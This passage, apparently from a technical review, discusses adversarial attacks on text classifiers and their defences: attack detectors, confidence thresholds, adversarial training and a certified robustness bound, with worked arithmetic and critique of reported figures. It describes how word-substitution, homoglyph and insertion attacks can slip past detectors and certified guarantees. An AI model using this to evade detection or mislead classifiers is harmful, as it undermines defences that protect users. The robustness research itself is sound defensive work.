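Rusert also showed three people each text with the classifier's and detector's answers, then asked them to judge whether an attack was taking place. They agreed with the detector on 87% of unaltered texts and 67% of texts altered by PWWS, an attack that swaps in synonyms. They agreed with it on 41% of his own altered texts. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 40 texts of each kind and the judges' agreement with one another was modest.

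Accepting an alarm only when the classifier's confidence is low restored much of the lost accuracy. This check is based on the assumption that most successful attacks move a text only just past the classifier's decision boundary. For the detector based on rare words, a confidence limit of about 0.9 raised accuracy on the misleading news items from 34.9% to 82.6%, but lowered detection of real attacks from 96.8% to 88.9%. The check would be less useful against an attack that kept changing words until the classifier gave the wrong label with high confidence.

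Adversarial training helped the detectors much less. Rusert retrained one detector on misleading reviews and repeated the attack. With a RoBERTa classifier, the detector's accuracy under attack rose from 11.0% to 16.4% after retraining. The study did not include RTD-Guard. Its second query might make it harder to mislead, but this has not been tested.

### What a certified bound guarantees

Even if every known attack fails, a better search might succeed. Certified methods try to rule this out for a defined set of changes. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, give each word $w$ a fixed list of synonyms $S(w)$, consisting of up to eight near neighbours in a space of word vectors. The permitted versions of a text are all those in which each word either stays the same or changes to one on its list. A certified classifier $f$ satisfies

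$$f(x') = f(x) = y \quad \text{for every permitted } x'.$$

Since there are too many permitted versions to test, the method instead limits how far the model's output can move when the word vectors change. Let $\delta_j$ be the change in the $j$-th input number. Suppose that the slope of output $F_i$ with respect to this number never exceeds $M_{ij}$, and that the matching curvature never exceeds $T_{ijk}$. Then

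$$|F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x)| \leq \sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j| + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|.$$

If a model has a single input number, a maximum slope of 2 and a maximum curvature of 4, changing the input by 0.1 can move each class score by at most $0.2 + 0.02 = 0.22$. If the correct class leads by 0.6, the label can't change, because the lead shrinks by at most 0.44 even when the two scores move in opposite directions. For a change of 0.2, the limit is 0.48 per score, or 0.96 for the lead. This is more than 0.6, so the label is no longer certified, though it may still stay the same because the worst case may not occur.

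In this form, the curvature term only loosens the bound, because $M$ already limits the slope everywhere in the permitted region. In the example, the output can't move by more than 0.2, but the curvature term raises the bound to 0.22. A curvature term would help if the first term used the actual slope at the original text. Penalising high curvature during training could still make a model more stable, and Bouri and colleagues use the curvature term this way. They add the sums of all entries in $M$ and $T$ to the training loss, each with its own weight.

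Bouri and colleagues tested the method on two older types of network, a convolutional network and a bidirectional LSTM. With the convolutional network on Yahoo questions, 90.7% of initially correct answers stayed correct under an attack using particle swarm optimisation, compared with 67.3% for an earlier method that limits only the slope. They call the 90.7% "certified robust accuracy", but it comes from running one attack and does not prove robustness to every permitted version of the text.

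The classifier's accuracy on unaltered questions was 63.3%, compared with 72.8% for the earlier method. If 90.7% of its correct answers stayed correct under attack, it was right on about 57% of all attacked questions. Under the paper's definition, the earlier method's 67.3% is also a share of its correct answers, which would make it right on 49% of all questions. However, the other defences' figures are all lower than their accuracy on unaltered text, as they would be if they were calculated over all questions. In that case, the earlier method would be ahead, at 67.3% to 57%.

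A complete proof would also have to follow each change through the whole network. For the LSTM, Bouri and colleagues calculate the curvature limits only for the last step in each direction, but a changed word near the middle of a text affects many steps before it reaches the last one. The method is also hard to extend to some other designs. In networks built from piecewise linear functions, the curvature is zero almost everywhere, so penalising it has no effect.

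Even a complete proof would apply only to words on the lists. A masked language model may replace "story" with "plot" even if "plot" is not among the eight nearest neighbours. The guarantee does not cover CLARE's insertions and merges because they change the number of words, which the method assumes is fixed. The lists would include some inflected forms, since forms of the same word tend to have similar vectors, but "been" might not be listed for "is". A word containing a homoglyph would not normally be on a list of synonyms.

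Longer lists would cover more changes but make the proof harder, because the bound has to allow for larger movements. They could also include words that change the correct label. If "dull" were on the list for "funny", a certified classifier would have to give "a funny film" and "a dull film" the same label, and one would be wrong.
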